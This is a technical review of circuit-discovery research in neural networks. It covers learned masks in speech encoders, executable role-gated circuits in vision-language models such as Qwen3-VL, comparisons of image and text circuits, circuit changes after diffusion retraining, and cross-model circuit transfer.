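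Whether a mask finds a computation already in the model or adds a new one depends a lot on its training target. The original DiscoGP rewards the circuit for giving the full model's answer. On GPT-2, this was nearly the same as rewarding the right answer, because the model was almost always right on the grammar and IOI tasks. Yu and colleagues left out the factual questions GPT-2 got wrong because they doubted that searching for a function the model doesn't perform would give meaningful results.

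Wei and colleagues describe the mask's training target only as the original model's output or the label. These two targets differ greatly in the speech encoders. Frozen wav2vec 2.0 misidentifies 42.4% of the vowels in its training recordings, so a mask trained on its answers would learn thousands of mistakes. The results suggest that Wei and colleagues used labels, at least for vowels. The circuit from a random HuBERT encoder with a random head correctly identifies 77.3% of the vowels, even though that model has no sensible answers to copy. The main wav2vec 2.0 circuit is also far too accurate to be a copy of the frozen model.

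Training the mask on the frozen model's own decisions, as in the DeiT-III study of class circuits, would help to distinguish a circuit that reproduces the model from one that has learned a better rule. The most informative recordings are those the model gets wrong. If the frozen model classifies "bit" as "bet", the first kind of circuit should make the same mistake on new recordings, whereas the second will label them "bit". Wav2vec 2.0 makes enough mistakes for a thorough test.

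Wei and colleagues consider masks better evidence than probes of what a model uses, since a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. That advantage is doubtful here because neither encoder is built to classify vowels. A mask trained on vowel labels therefore shows what the encoder's parts can be used for, as a probe does, and it has far more freedom than a probe to learn the task itself.

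Wei and colleagues report only averages, so it is also unclear whether the three runs on each task found the same circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran DiscoGP's edge mask 20 times on IOI in GPT-2, from different starting values and without any penalty for overlap. Accuracy averaged 99.95%, but of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 20 appeared in every circuit.

### Cutting connections to save memory

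Like Edge Pruning, DiscoGP has to compute a separate sum of earlier outputs for every query, key, value and MLP input. With B blocks of H heads, the number of edges grows roughly as H²B², which Wei and colleagues call quartic growth. Doubling the depth roughly quadruples the number of edges, and doubling both depth and heads multiplies it by about 16.

For 12 blocks of 12 heads, their formula gives 32,491 edges. The gates take up almost no memory, but storing a separate copy of the signal each gate controls takes about 5 GB for one second of speech (50 vectors of 768 numbers). Wei and colleagues could not fit the edge search for HuBERT on a 24 GB GPU.

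About 96% of the edges lead into queries, keys and values. Wei and colleagues noticed that the trained masks had closed most of the query and key connections from early blocks, so they tried cutting such connections before the search. Each affected input then receives output only from the current block and the one before it. The evidence for this shortcut is mixed. In the key masks of block 10, for example, most early connections were closed when the search started from block 4, but there was no clear pattern when the search included every block.

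They tested three versions. The first restricts queries and keys, the second also restricts values, and the third also restricts MLP inputs. The table gives accuracy for HuBERT / wav2vec 2.0.

| Task | All connections | Queries and keys cut | Values cut too | MLP inputs cut too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicing | 96.9% / 97.7% | 97.1% / 97.2% | 97.4% / 96.1% | 94.6% / 90.1% |
| Consonants | 79.4% / 81.2% | 75.1% / 82.5% | 73.1% / 83.6% | 8.3% / 35.7% |
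| Keywords | 91.4% / 94.1% | 90.5% / 93.7% | 90.3% / 93.6% | 70.1% / 73.4% |
| Emotion | 63.5% / 64.0% | 60.8% / 64.5% | 60.7% / 64.8% | 59.0% / 59.9% |

Wei and colleagues recommend cutting queries, keys and values but not the MLP inputs. This reduces the number of edges from 32,491 to about 12,400. The reduction is larger in deeper models, and with 24 such blocks the number would fall from about 134,000 to about 27,000. With the recommended version, HuBERT loses up to 6.3 points of accuracy on these tasks, while wav2vec 2.0 loses at most 1.6 points and improves on consonants by 2.4. Wei and colleagues also found this version the best compromise on GPT-2 and a small Llama model.

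They explain the collapse in the last column by saying that attention heads mostly route information, while MLP blocks store it. But they never cut the MLP inputs alone. They cut them only after queries, keys and values had lost their distant connections, so early information could hardly reach later blocks except in short steps. The collapse may only show that the model needs some long connections, whichever blocks they lead to.

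The method that needs less computation can change which circuits are found, because a circuit cannot include a connection that the search has already removed. Wei and colleagues say that the method does not change the circuits, but the differences in accuracy confirm that it did.

However, removing connections sometimes improves accuracy. With a weight mask alone, HuBERT identified 84.9% of the vowels, and adding the edge mask raised this to 89.2%. But on consonants, adding the edge mask lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 79.4%. Wei and colleagues suggest stopping the edge search when accuracy starts to fall.

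### Merging 39 sound circuits

In *CircuitTree*, Wei and colleagues used DiscoGP to find 39 smaller circuits in HuBERT, one for each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants. Each circuit only detects whether a syllable contains its sound. The team then tried to merge the circuits into a system that transcribes whole syllables.

Taking the union of two masks worked badly, partly because some circuits keep 2 to 3% of the weights and others 15 to 20%, so the denser circuit dominates. The merging method instead rescales each mask towards the geometric mean of the densities. If one circuit keeps 2% of a weight matrix and another keeps 18%, the geometric mean is 6%, so the method multiplies the first mask by 3 and the second by 1/3. It then goes through the matrices one at a time and merges the masks only if every circuit stays almost as accurate.

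The merged vowel circuits identified 81.8% of the vowels, down from 82.3% before merging. *CircuitTree* compares these figures with 86.4% for the full frozen encoder, but the earlier study measured that accuracy on training recordings. The encoder identified 79.8% on test recordings, so the merged circuits again seem to do better than the full encoder.

The merged system transcribed 64.8% of whole syllables correctly, compared with 66.0% for the unmerged circuits. At least some of the sounds share a merged mask in 99.5% of the matrices, but all of the sounds share one in only 30.3%. This merger is much larger than earlier ones in GPT-2, which combined pairs of circuits. The result is better evidence that masks can be combined than that HuBERT is built from reusable parts, because a gate that multiplies a weight by 3 gives the circuit a weight that HuBERT never had. The system can also transcribe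 syllables partly because of its design, in which another circuit decides whether the consonant or the vowel comes first and the system puts the two answers in that order.

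## Masks by token type in vision-language models

A vision-language model already answers questions in words, so researchers can train a mask to reproduce its answers without human labels or the added classification head that a speech encoder needs to classify vowels. The model's input also mixes several kinds of token, and an attention head that matters for updating the words of a question may be useless for updating the patches of an image. In *Executable Decision Circuits of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2026) therefore gave each kind of token its own gates. Their circuits also run without the full model, which makes them much faster.

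### From a picture to an answer

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns a picture into vectors, and a small adapter converts these into image tokens that the language model can process alongside words. In Qwen3-VL, the adapter merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one token (Qwen, 2025). A picture of 640 by 480 pixels becomes 300 image tokens.

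The image tokens come before the question tokens, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Question tokens can therefore attend to the image, but the activations at the image tokens don't depend on the question. If a user asks 16 questions about one image, the model needs to process the image tokens only once.

Shijo and colleagues turned every question into a choice between lettered options. The model's decision is the letter to which it gives the highest probability as the next token. They divided the prompt into six token roles:

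| Role | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Header | Fixed text before the picture |
| Image | The image tokens |
| End of image | A marker after the picture |
| Question | The question and its options |
| Instruction | A fixed instruction and the end of the chat format |
| Readout | The last position, which gives the answer |

The header cannot read the picture or the question, so its vectors never change. The circuit stores them once and needs no gates there.

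### Gates for each role

The mask covers only the language model and uses hard concrete gates. An attention head runs for a given token role only if four gates are open: one for the layer's attention block, one for the head, one for the block in that role, and one for the head in that role. The mask can therefore keep a head for question tokens and remove it for image tokens. Each MLP block has one gate for the block and another for each role, and each neuron has one gate that all roles share.

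Closing a gate stops a component from updating a token, but attention can still carry information from that token to later ones. For example, if a layer has no open gates for image tokens, its attention heads can still copy information from the image to the question.

### Why fixed means let the circuit run alone

The circuits from multi-granular node pruning cannot replace the full model, because the full model has to process the corrupted inputs first. Shijo and colleagues instead ran the full model on 30 training images and stored each component's mean activation for each role. An average over all positions would mostly reflect the image tokens, because there are so many of them.

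A component with a fixed output adds a constant to the residual stream, so its weights are no longer needed. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) used this idea on GPT-2 small in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. Each of the model's attention heads has 196,608 weights (4 × 768 × 64), which mean ablation replaces with one vector of 768 numbers. The smallest circuits in the paper had 82.77% fewer parameters than the full model. Most circuit-finding software doesn't make the model smaller or faster, because it computes every component and then overwrites the outputs of those outside the circuit.

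### A limit on lost fidelity

Instead of choosing a size penalty, the user chooses a tolerance ε, the highest acceptable KL divergence between the answers of the full model and the circuit. Training looks for the smallest circuit within that limit. The loss is

fidelity loss + (ρ / W) × size,

where ρ rises from 0 to 1 over the first 1,500 steps. Size is a weighted average of the shares of heads, MLP blocks and neurons kept, with neurons counting three times as much as the others.

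Every 200 steps, the method rounds the gates, measures the circuit's KL divergence D on validation questions, and sets W:

- If D is below ε, W = 0.002 / (ε − D), up to a maximum of 1.
- Otherwise, W = 1 + 10 × (D − ε) / ε.

With a tolerance of 0.25, this gives:

| Validation KL | W | Size penalty (1/W, once ρ is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.230 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.248 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.275 | 2 | 0.5 |

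The pressure to remove components is strong while the circuit is well within the limit and falls sharply near it. At the end, the researchers choose the smallest saved circuit that met the limit on the validation questions. This circuit can still exceed the limit on test questions.

In a test on Qwen3-VL-2B, this rule kept 15.8% of the computation at a KL of 0.238. A fixed penalty of 30 did almost as well, keeping 17.1% at the same KL, but a penalty of 100 exceeded the tolerance and a penalty of 10 kept 30.2%. The rule's main benefit is therefore avoiding a search for the right penalty.

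Measuring the rounded circuit also matters. When Shijo and colleagues set the penalty from the training loss instead, the half-open gates had a KL of only 0.08 late in training, while the rounded circuit had 0.31, so the rule kept removing components after the rounded circuit had passed the limit.

### Training on swapped pictures

A circuit can match many of the model's answers while using little information from the image. If most bananas in the training images are yellow, it can learn to answer "yellow" to any question about a banana.

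To discourage this, each training step also alters the image tokens but keeps the question and options the same. It either swaps all the image tokens for those of another picture, swaps only a random share of them, or replaces them with an average token. The circuit must match the full model's answer on the altered input, even if the question no longer makes sense. The fidelity loss is the sum of the KL divergences on the normal and altered inputs.

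### How much computation the answers need

Shijo and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL (2, 4 and 8 billion parameters), Gemma-3-4B and InternVL3-8B on four benchmarks. GQA has questions about objects in photographs and their properties and relations, POPE about whether an object is present, and AI2D about science diagrams. MME has yes-or-no questions of 14 types. They trained each mask on about 3,000 questions, or 950 for MME.

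The table shows the range across the five models at a tolerance of 0.25. Computation means the language model's matrix multiplications for 16 questions about one picture.

| Benchmark | Computation kept | Same answer as full model | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 4.1–13.6% | 92.4–94.2% | −0.8 to +0.6 |
| GQA | 13.9–26.8% | 86.9–89.8% | −3.5 to +0.2 |
| MME | 17.7–34.6% | 83.6–89.8% | −5.3 to +0.2 |
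| AI2D | 32.8–42.2% | 83.2–89.2% | −4.0 to +0.2 |

Detecting an object evidently uses a much smaller part of the language model than reading a diagram does. Random circuits with the same number of heads and MLP blocks in each layer and role did no better than guessing, so circuit size alone does not explain the results.

The changes in accuracy understate how much the circuits differ from the models. On AI2D, the circuit in Qwen3-VL-2B lost only one point of accuracy but gave a different answer to 16.8% of the questions. Most of its new mistakes were offset by questions that only the circuit got right, or replaced one wrong answer with another. The average KL can also hide failures on a few types of question, which Shijo and colleagues suggest is why three of the models lost about five points on MME.

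At the stricter tolerance of 0.15, accuracy stayed within about one point of the full model's in 16 of the 20 cases. The circuits needed between 6.4% and 71.2% of the computation.

Three runs with different random seeds gave circuits of nearly the same size and fidelity, with standard deviations of at most 2.2 percentage points for computation and 0.026 for KL. The parts kept varied more between runs. For Qwen3-VL-8B on GQA, two runs shared 68% of their combined heads (counted separately for each role), compared with 37% for random circuits of the same size, and 38% of their combined neurons, compared with 26%.

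The size of a circuit also depends on the amount of training data. On GQA, the circuit in Qwen3-VL-2B kept 21.7% of the computation after training on 300 questions and 13.4% after training on 10,000, with about the same KL. The percentages in the table are therefore upper limits on the computation needed for the answers.

### Faster answers

On the two models with 8 billion parameters, the circuits made the language model up to 10.9 times faster with 16 questions per picture. The whole system ran only 1.7 to 2.7 times faster, because the image encoder still runs in full. For Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, the two speed-ups (10.9 and 2.7) imply that the encoder takes about 30% of the original running time. Even if the language model took no time, the system would be only about 3.3 times faster.

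The speedup grows with the number of questions per picture, because the encoder's running time is spread over more questions. For the same model and benchmark, the whole system was 1.7 times faster with one question and 4.9 times faster with 64. The smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, which ran on a different graphics card, was up to 4.8 times faster with 16 questions.

Removing computation can save proportionally less time, because graphics processors handle some matrix sizes much more efficiently than others. The researchers therefore padded each set of neurons with zeros to a multiple of 128. This added operations, but on AI2D it raised the speed-up of Qwen3-VL-8B's language model from 1.2 to 2.8 times.

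### What the role gates and swapped pictures contribute

Shijo and colleagues compared their method with Haider-Mean, an adaptation of multi-granular node pruning. It uses fixed means for each role instead of corrupted inputs, so its circuits can also run alone. The table compares the two methods, and versions of the new method that each lack one part, for Qwen3-VL-8B on GQA.

| Method | Computation kept | KL | KL with swapped pictures |
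|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 16.9% | 0.212 | 0.354 |
| Same gates for all roles | 27.8% | 0.217 | – |
| No training on swapped pictures | 16.7% | 0.256 | 0.558 |
| No swapped pictures, twice the data | 16.3% | 0.243 | 0.512 |
| Haider-Mean, larger circuit | 43.5% | 0.184 | – |
| Haider-Mean, smaller circuit | 35.0% | 0.290 | – |

Separate gates for each role cut the computation by about two fifths at nearly the same KL. The circuit kept 28.2% of the model's weights with role gates and 27.3% without them, so the saving comes from applying about the same number of weights to fewer tokens.

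Training on swapped pictures makes the circuit more faithful but not smaller. Its KL fell on swapped pictures, as expected, and also on normal inputs. Doubling the training data without swaps gave a smaller improvement. Using both swaps and twice the data lowered the KL on swapped pictures to 0.290.

Shijo and colleagues also tested whether this training makes a circuit rely more on the picture. They blocked question tokens from reading the image in the layers where those tokens do so in their circuit. The KL rose by 0.61 in the circuit trained with swaps, 0.47 in the circuit trained without them, and 0.97 in the full model. Training on swaps therefore brought the circuit closer to the full model's sensitivity, but a large gap remained.

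Role gates and swapped pictures explain only part of the lead over Haider-Mean. Haider-Mean still needed more computation when the researchers gave it the same role gates, and the new method stayed well ahead without swapped pictures. Other differences in the training objective must matter too. The comparison is also weak evidence about the original method of Haider and colleagues, which uses corrupted inputs.

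Another comparison supports training the gates together. Shijo and colleagues ranked the components of Qwen3-VL-2B by activation patching or by a gradient-based score, then built circuits from the top of each ranking, using the same means and validation limit as for the learned masks. These circuits needed 51 to 76% of the computation, compared with 5 to 36% for the learned masks.

### Question heads early, readout heads late

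The circuits have a similar layout in all five models. Heads that update the question are mostly in the first half of the language model, at an average depth of 22 to 37%. Heads that update the readout are later, at 56 to 81%. The question heads came earlier on average than the readout heads in all 60 circuits from the three seeds. In 18 of the 20 main circuits, the instruction and end-of-image tokens received only fixed means.

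The components kept for image tokens vary much more across models and benchmarks. On GQA and POPE, the circuits in Qwen3-VL-2B kept no attention heads for image tokens and only two MLP blocks, in layers 0 and 10. On AI2D, the circuit in the same model kept attention heads for image tokens in the middle layers. The circuits in Gemma-3-4B kept some attention heads for image tokens on every benchmark.

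To see which tokens read from which, the researchers froze each circuit and trained a second mask over reads, with one gate for each pair of roles in each layer, such as "question reads image in layer 5". In Qwen3-VL-2B, the second mask closed 35 to 49% of the remaining reads. In all the models, the question reads the image in early and middle layers, and the readout reads the question in later layers. In 16 of the 20 circuits, the readout never reads the image directly.

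In some circuits, image tokens also read from each other. Qwen3-VL-2B's circuit for AI2D kept these connections in layers 5 to 12, perhaps to relate the parts of a diagram, but the model could answer most GQA and POPE questions without them. Its image encoder had already combined information from different patches before the language model received the image tokens.

Qwen3-VL may also get visual information from features that bypass the gates. The model takes these features from three intermediate levels of the image encoder and adds them to the image tokens in the first three layers of the language model. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested their importance by recolouring an object in only one version of the picture. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, changing the main image tokens changed 65 to 74% of the answers about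 the object's colour, while changing only the added features changed none. The added features probably have little effect on answers to simple colour questions, although they had more influence when the main image was degraded.

It is also plausible that many image tokens need little processing. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) finds that information about specific objects is concentrated in a subset of the image tokens. Removing tokens from that subset harms performance noticeably more than removing the same number of "dead" tokens.

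### Enough for the answer, or used by the model?

These circuits show that a small part of the language model is enough to reproduce most of its decisions when everything else is held constant, but the full model may also rely on other parts to reach those decisions. This is a particular concern with fixed means, which make compensating solutions more likely.

The best evidence that the circuits reflect the full model is that both pass information from the picture to the question and then to the readout. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, had found this route in full LLaVA models without training a mask. They blocked attention between chosen tokens in nine layers at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell. Blocking attention from the question to the picture in the earliest layers lowered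 it by about 60% on average. A second, smaller drop came around layer 10, mostly from blocking the patches that showed the objects the question was about. Blocking attention from the readout to the question in the middle layers also lowered the probability, but blocking attention from the readout directly to the picture had little effect.

Shijo and colleagues made similar cuts in their circuits and in the full models. The table shows the share of decisions that changed, first for the full model and then for the circuit.

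| Change | Qwen3-VL-2B, GQA | Qwen3-VL-8B, GQA | Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question cannot read picture, middle layers | 31% / 31% | 27% / 32% | 26% / 48% |
| Readout cannot read question, late layers | 27% / 33% | 15% / 40% | 7% / 48% |
| Readout cannot read picture, all layers | 1% / 1% | 1% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Instruction updates set to means | 10% / 0% | 9% / 0% | 19% / 0% |
| Image updates outside the circuit set to means | 8% / 0% | 6% / 0% | 6% / 0% |
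| Late readout updates set to means | 64% / 64% | 63% / 62% | 45% / 48% |

The zeros for instruction and image updates follow from the design, because the circuits already replace those updates with means. The same replacement changed up to 19% of the full model's decisions, so the full model uses computation that the circuits leave out.

The second row shows a difference in the other direction. On POPE, the 8-billion-parameter model does almost as well when its readout cannot read the question in the late layers, but its circuit fails. The full model apparently has another route for this information, perhaps through the final layers, which this cut leaves intact. The mask removed that route from the circuit.

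The close match in the last row is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because almost any working circuit would fail in the same way. Without late updates, the readout has little information to use, and the 45 to 48% of yes-or-no answers that change is about what guessing would produce.

The circuits are also specific to their task. When the researchers used the POPE circuit from Qwen3-VL-8B on AI2D, accuracy fell by 57.8 points, to about chance. Part of the drop may be unrelated to diagrams, because POPE has only two options and its circuit never had to produce a third or fourth letter. The AI2D circuit, however, lost only 0.4 points on POPE.

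Measuring what the full model uses requires experiments on the full model. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) runs such experiments with two gates for each attention head, one for what it reads from the picture and one for what it reads from text. Closing one gate alone shows whether that route supports or opposes the model's decision, although this would miss redundant heads. Shijo and colleagues' paired cuts are a useful complement, and would be more informative with a test of whether each cut changes the same decisions in the circuit as in the full model.

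## Comparing circuits between images and text and between models

Shijo and colleagues used role-based masks to find small circuits that answer questions about pictures, but they did not show whether a model would use the same circuit if the prompt described the picture in words. If it did, researchers could apply much of what they know about text circuits to images. A similar question is whether different models use similar circuits, since a known circuit in one model might help researchers find its counterpart in another.

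"The same circuit" in images and text, or in two models, can mean circuits made of the same components (a shared location) or circuits whose different components do the same job (a shared function). The success of one search method in both cases is not, by itself, evidence of either.

### One task in pictures and in words

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, wrote five tasks in two versions each:

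- counting objects in a picture or in a list of words;
- solving a sum shown as an image or typed as text;
- naming the colour of an object from its place in a row;
- recalling a fact about a person or landmark from a photograph or a name;
- judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral.

In tests of Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, the model did better with text than with pictures in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The gap was sometimes large. Gemma, for example, named the right colour 76.1% of the time from text and 46.0% from pictures. Pixtral, however, counted objects better from pictures.

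The researchers used attribution patching rather than a trained mask. They scored every attention head and MLP neuron at every token position, averaging the gradient over five points. They then took the smallest set of top-scoring components that recovered more than 80% of the model's performance when the rest were given counterfactual activations. The text circuits contained 1 to 20% of the components, and the visual circuits contained 3 to 20%.

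They split each circuit by position into a data part (the picture or the text that replaces it), a query part (the question) and a generation part (the last token, which gives the answer). The questions are almost identical in the two versions, so their positions match. No single word corresponds to an image patch, so for the data parts the researchers ignored position and compared only which heads and neurons appeared. They measured overlap as

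(IoU − IoU of random circuits) / (1 − IoU of random circuits),

where IoU (intersection over union) is another name for Jaccard similarity. A score of 0 means chance and 1 means identical circuits. The average was about 0 for the data parts, 12% for the query parts and 38% for the generation parts.

Nikankin and colleagues then swapped parts between the two circuits. For example, they ran the text task with the query part of the visual circuit and the rest of the text circuit. Swapping the query or generation parts did little harm to performance, while swapping the data parts was no better than using random components. They conclude that, across images and text, the model handles the question and the answer with different components that have the same function, but processes the data itself in different ways.

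The evidence that the two circuits share a function is good, but it may come only from the components they have in common. The measure of overlap counts every component equally, and the exchanged part still contains the shared components. If these few produce most of the effect, the exchange will succeed whatever the others do. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. It ranks the attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B that most influence whether the model follows an image or a text. Only five of the top 40 heads are the same in both cases, but all five are in the top ten. Exchanging only the components that the two circuits do not share would show whether those components also have the same function.

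### The same layers, but different heads and neurons

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, reached a different conclusion about one of the same models. They also used attribution patching without a mask, but scored whole attention and MLP blocks. When a text model recalls a fact, early blocks matter at the tokens that name the person or place, and middle-to-late blocks matter at the last token. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both groups of blocks for photographs too. Three LLaVA models used only the middle-to-late blocks.

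Nikankin and colleagues found almost no overlap between the data parts of the image and text circuits in Gemma-3-12B, even on factual recall. Both results can be right, because the model may process names and photographs in the same early layers but with different heads and neurons. The circuits would then overlap when compared by layer, but not when compared by head or neuron.

Training seems to matter as well. Venhoff and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the object in a picture from each layer's activations. The classifiers did well on early-layer activations in Gemma and Qwen, but only on middle-to-late-layer activations in the LLaVA models. By those layers, the information has passed the early MLP blocks that look up facts about a name. Of 14 vision-language models, 11 recalled facts less accurately from pictures than their language models did from names.

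In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked at individual features in the smaller Gemma-3-4B. They replaced its MLP blocks with transcoders and grouped the resulting features into circuits by hand. Features that combined the look of something with its meaning appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. When the researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars and switched on those for Earth, the model's answer changed accordingly. So these features affect the output, at least in the version with transcoders.

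### Feeding late image states back to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues found that the activations at image tokens gradually become more similar to those at the matching text tokens. This happens mostly in later layers, after the question tokens have already read the picture. They therefore tried back-patching:

1. Run the model on a picture and save the image-token activations from a later layer, or from a block of three or five layers.
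2. Run it again, and put the saved activations into earlier layers at the same image tokens.
3. Let the rest of the model continue as usual.

This raised accuracy on the visual tasks by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32% of the gap with text. It also added 3.2 to 4.6 points on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. Repeating the procedure several times on one picture usually made the model worse.

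The researchers reported the best pair of source and destination layers for each model and task, so the gains are probably partly due to chance. Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, so as a control they applied it to the text tasks, where it helped less in about 79% of settings. But Qwen and Gemma already solved about 99% of the typed sums, so their accuracy on that task could hardly improve.

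Back-patching helped little with factual recall, where the gain was between 0.3 and 2.4 points. In LLaVA models, Venhoff and colleagues found that it recovered 13% of the answers that the language model got right and the vision-language model got wrong. Copying in early MLP outputs from the language model, which was given the name, recovered 35% when they chose the position by a gradient score and 16% when they chose it at random. The comparison favours the copied outputs because they come from a model that had answered correctly, but it still suggests that late image states are a poor substitute for what the early blocks compute from a name.

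The explanation may not hold for every model either. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in PaliGemma-3B by putting image states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17. The model's output hardly changed (a KL divergence of 0.20), while the same change to the text states gave 34.23. They infer that image states change little across layers, in which case back-patching them would have little effect. However, the text states included the last token, from which the model computes its answer, so a large effect was inevitable. The small effect for images could also mean that the last layers make little use of the image states.

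### When a language model becomes a diffusion model

Comparing locations between two models is easiest when one was made from the other, because every head then has an obvious counterpart. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the text-only Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Of the 6,312 neurons active in at least one model on reasoning tasks, 4,703 were active in both. This overlap is much higher than the overlaps between visual and textual circuits, but an active neuron doesn't necessarily affect the answer.

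Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied a more drastic change, in which an autoregressive language model is retrained as a masked diffusion model. An autoregressive model, the ordinary kind, predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over one or more steps, using the text on both sides. Retraining an existing model can save computation compared with training a diffusion model from scratch. Kong and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B with their retrained versions, Dream and DiffuLLaMA.

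Two of their tasks, IOI and greater-than, depend only on earlier text. The other two depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers into a sum that reaches a target, and in infilling it supplies a missing phrase. For each pair of models, the researchers chose 500 examples that both got right and kept the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores. They trained no mask, and they do not treat these edges as complete circuits. They also calculated the average depth,

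Σ (layer × total score in that layer) / Σ (total score in that layer).

| Task | Models | Shared edges (IoU) | Average depth before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Qwen → Dream | 19.3% | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| | LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | 8.8% | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen → Dream | 29.0% | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| | LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | 5.4% | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen → Dream | 0.8% | 16.5 → 4.8 |
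| | LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | 3.2% | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen → Dream | 22.5% | 13.7 → 3.8 |
| | LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | 1.8% | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining mostly preserves the old mechanism when earlier text is enough, and moves the computation to earlier layers when it is not. The result for Countdown is clear in both pairs. The overlaps fit the conclusion less well, since Qwen and Dream share more edges on infilling than on IOI, and LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA share few on any task. The large shift on infilling also depends on how many steps Dream takes to fill in the phrase. Its average depth was 3.8 with the three steps used in the main experiment, but about 10.6 with two or four steps, which reduces the shift from 10 layers to 3.

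The overlap depends on the corrupted input. Corrupting the IOI sentences in a different way raised the share of common edges from 19.3% to 39.0%. A single figure is therefore a poor measure of how much of a circuit survives retraining.

Their ablations provide better evidence. An overlap of 19.3% between two sets of 1,000 edges is about 320 shared edges. Removing these lowered accuracy on IOI to 28.1%, while removing the same number of unshared edges left it at about 92%. So circuits that overlap only modestly can still share their most important parts, and this may be true of the visual and textual circuits.

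For Countdown, removing the top-ranked components in layers 2–8 of a diffusion model lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, compared with 89.4% for the controls. The two diffusion models solved only 32% and 48% of the full task, so the 91.2% was presumably measured on an easier selection of examples.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of diffusion, because retraining also changed the data and the way the model produces its answer. Training the original model further on the same text, still from left to right, would show how much the circuits change without the switch to diffusion.

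### Predicting a large model's circuit from a small one

Two models of different sizes have no such one-to-one match. Llama 3 1B has 528 attention heads and MLP blocks, while the 3B model has 700. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, train a map from one set to the other. Their method, DFA, has four steps:

1. Score every component of the small (source) model for a task by attribution patching. This gives a vector s with 528 numbers.
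2. Multiply s by a trainable matrix W with 528 × 700 entries. This predicts a score for each component of the large (target) model.
3. Turn each predicted score into a gate with a sigmoid function, and apply the gates to the large model with counterfactual ablation.
4. Change W to reduce the KL divergence between the target model's normal output and its output with the gates, plus λ times the average gate value.

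This is the usual objective for a learned mask, except that training changes W instead of the gates. The gates stay soft, and the predicted scores then rank the components. Training uses no attribution scores from the target model, but it must run that model many times.

DFA predicts which components matter in the target, but it does not test whether a head in the small model does the same job as the heads that W links it to.

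Shao and colleagues measured CPR on the six tasks of *MIB*, which include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. An untrained W scored about 0.25. The table gives averages over the tasks, each tested with a W trained on all the others. "Direct" means that they ran attribution patching on the target model itself.

| Source → target | Direct | DFA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B → 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 |
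| Llama 3, 1B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3, 3B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 |

DFA beats direct attribution only for the first pair, where direct attribution is very weak. In the 3B model, direct attribution scores between 0.25 and 0.28 on IOI and both arithmetic tasks, barely above an untrained W. When direct attribution works well, as in the 8B model and in Qwen, DFA scores far lower. In GPT-2 medium and large, direct attribution scores at least 1.30 on IOI, while DFA stays at 0.25.

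Shao and colleagues also report the ratio of the two scores, which makes DFA look better because it doesn't subtract the baseline. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the best version of DFA scores 0.30 and direct attribution scores 1.07. They count this as 28% recovery, but an untrained W would already get 23%.

Several controls suggest that the map for the first Llama pair uses information from the small model. Shuffling the small model's scores lowered the average to about 0.30, and shuffling the columns of W lowered it to about 0.27. Matching layers by relative depth did no better than an untrained W. Training W to predict the target's attribution scores directly gave 0.31, so learning from interventions on the target worked better. Replacing W with a small neural network helped when the training and test tasks were the same or closely related, but scored only 0.32 on held-out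 tasks.

Some of the held-out tasks closely resembled training tasks, however. When the researchers tested addition, the training tasks included subtraction. When they tested the easy science questions, the training tasks included the hard ones, and vice versa. Only IOI, where DFA scored 0.31, and the multiple-choice questions, where it scored 0.48, had no similar task in training.

W may also be limited by the small number of training tasks. If each task supplies one vector of scores, gradient descent changes W only along those few vectors, so the prediction for a new task is roughly a blend of the predictions learned for the training tasks, weighted by how similar the source scores are. A useful control would be to train a single mask on the other five tasks in the target model, without any source model. If that mask did as well as the predicted one, the transfer would be between tasks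 rather than between models.

With only one training task, W can produce any mask, so testing on that task amounts to training an ordinary node mask. Even then, the average score for the first Llama pair was only 0.38. Poorly trained gates may therefore limit DFA as much as differences between the models do.

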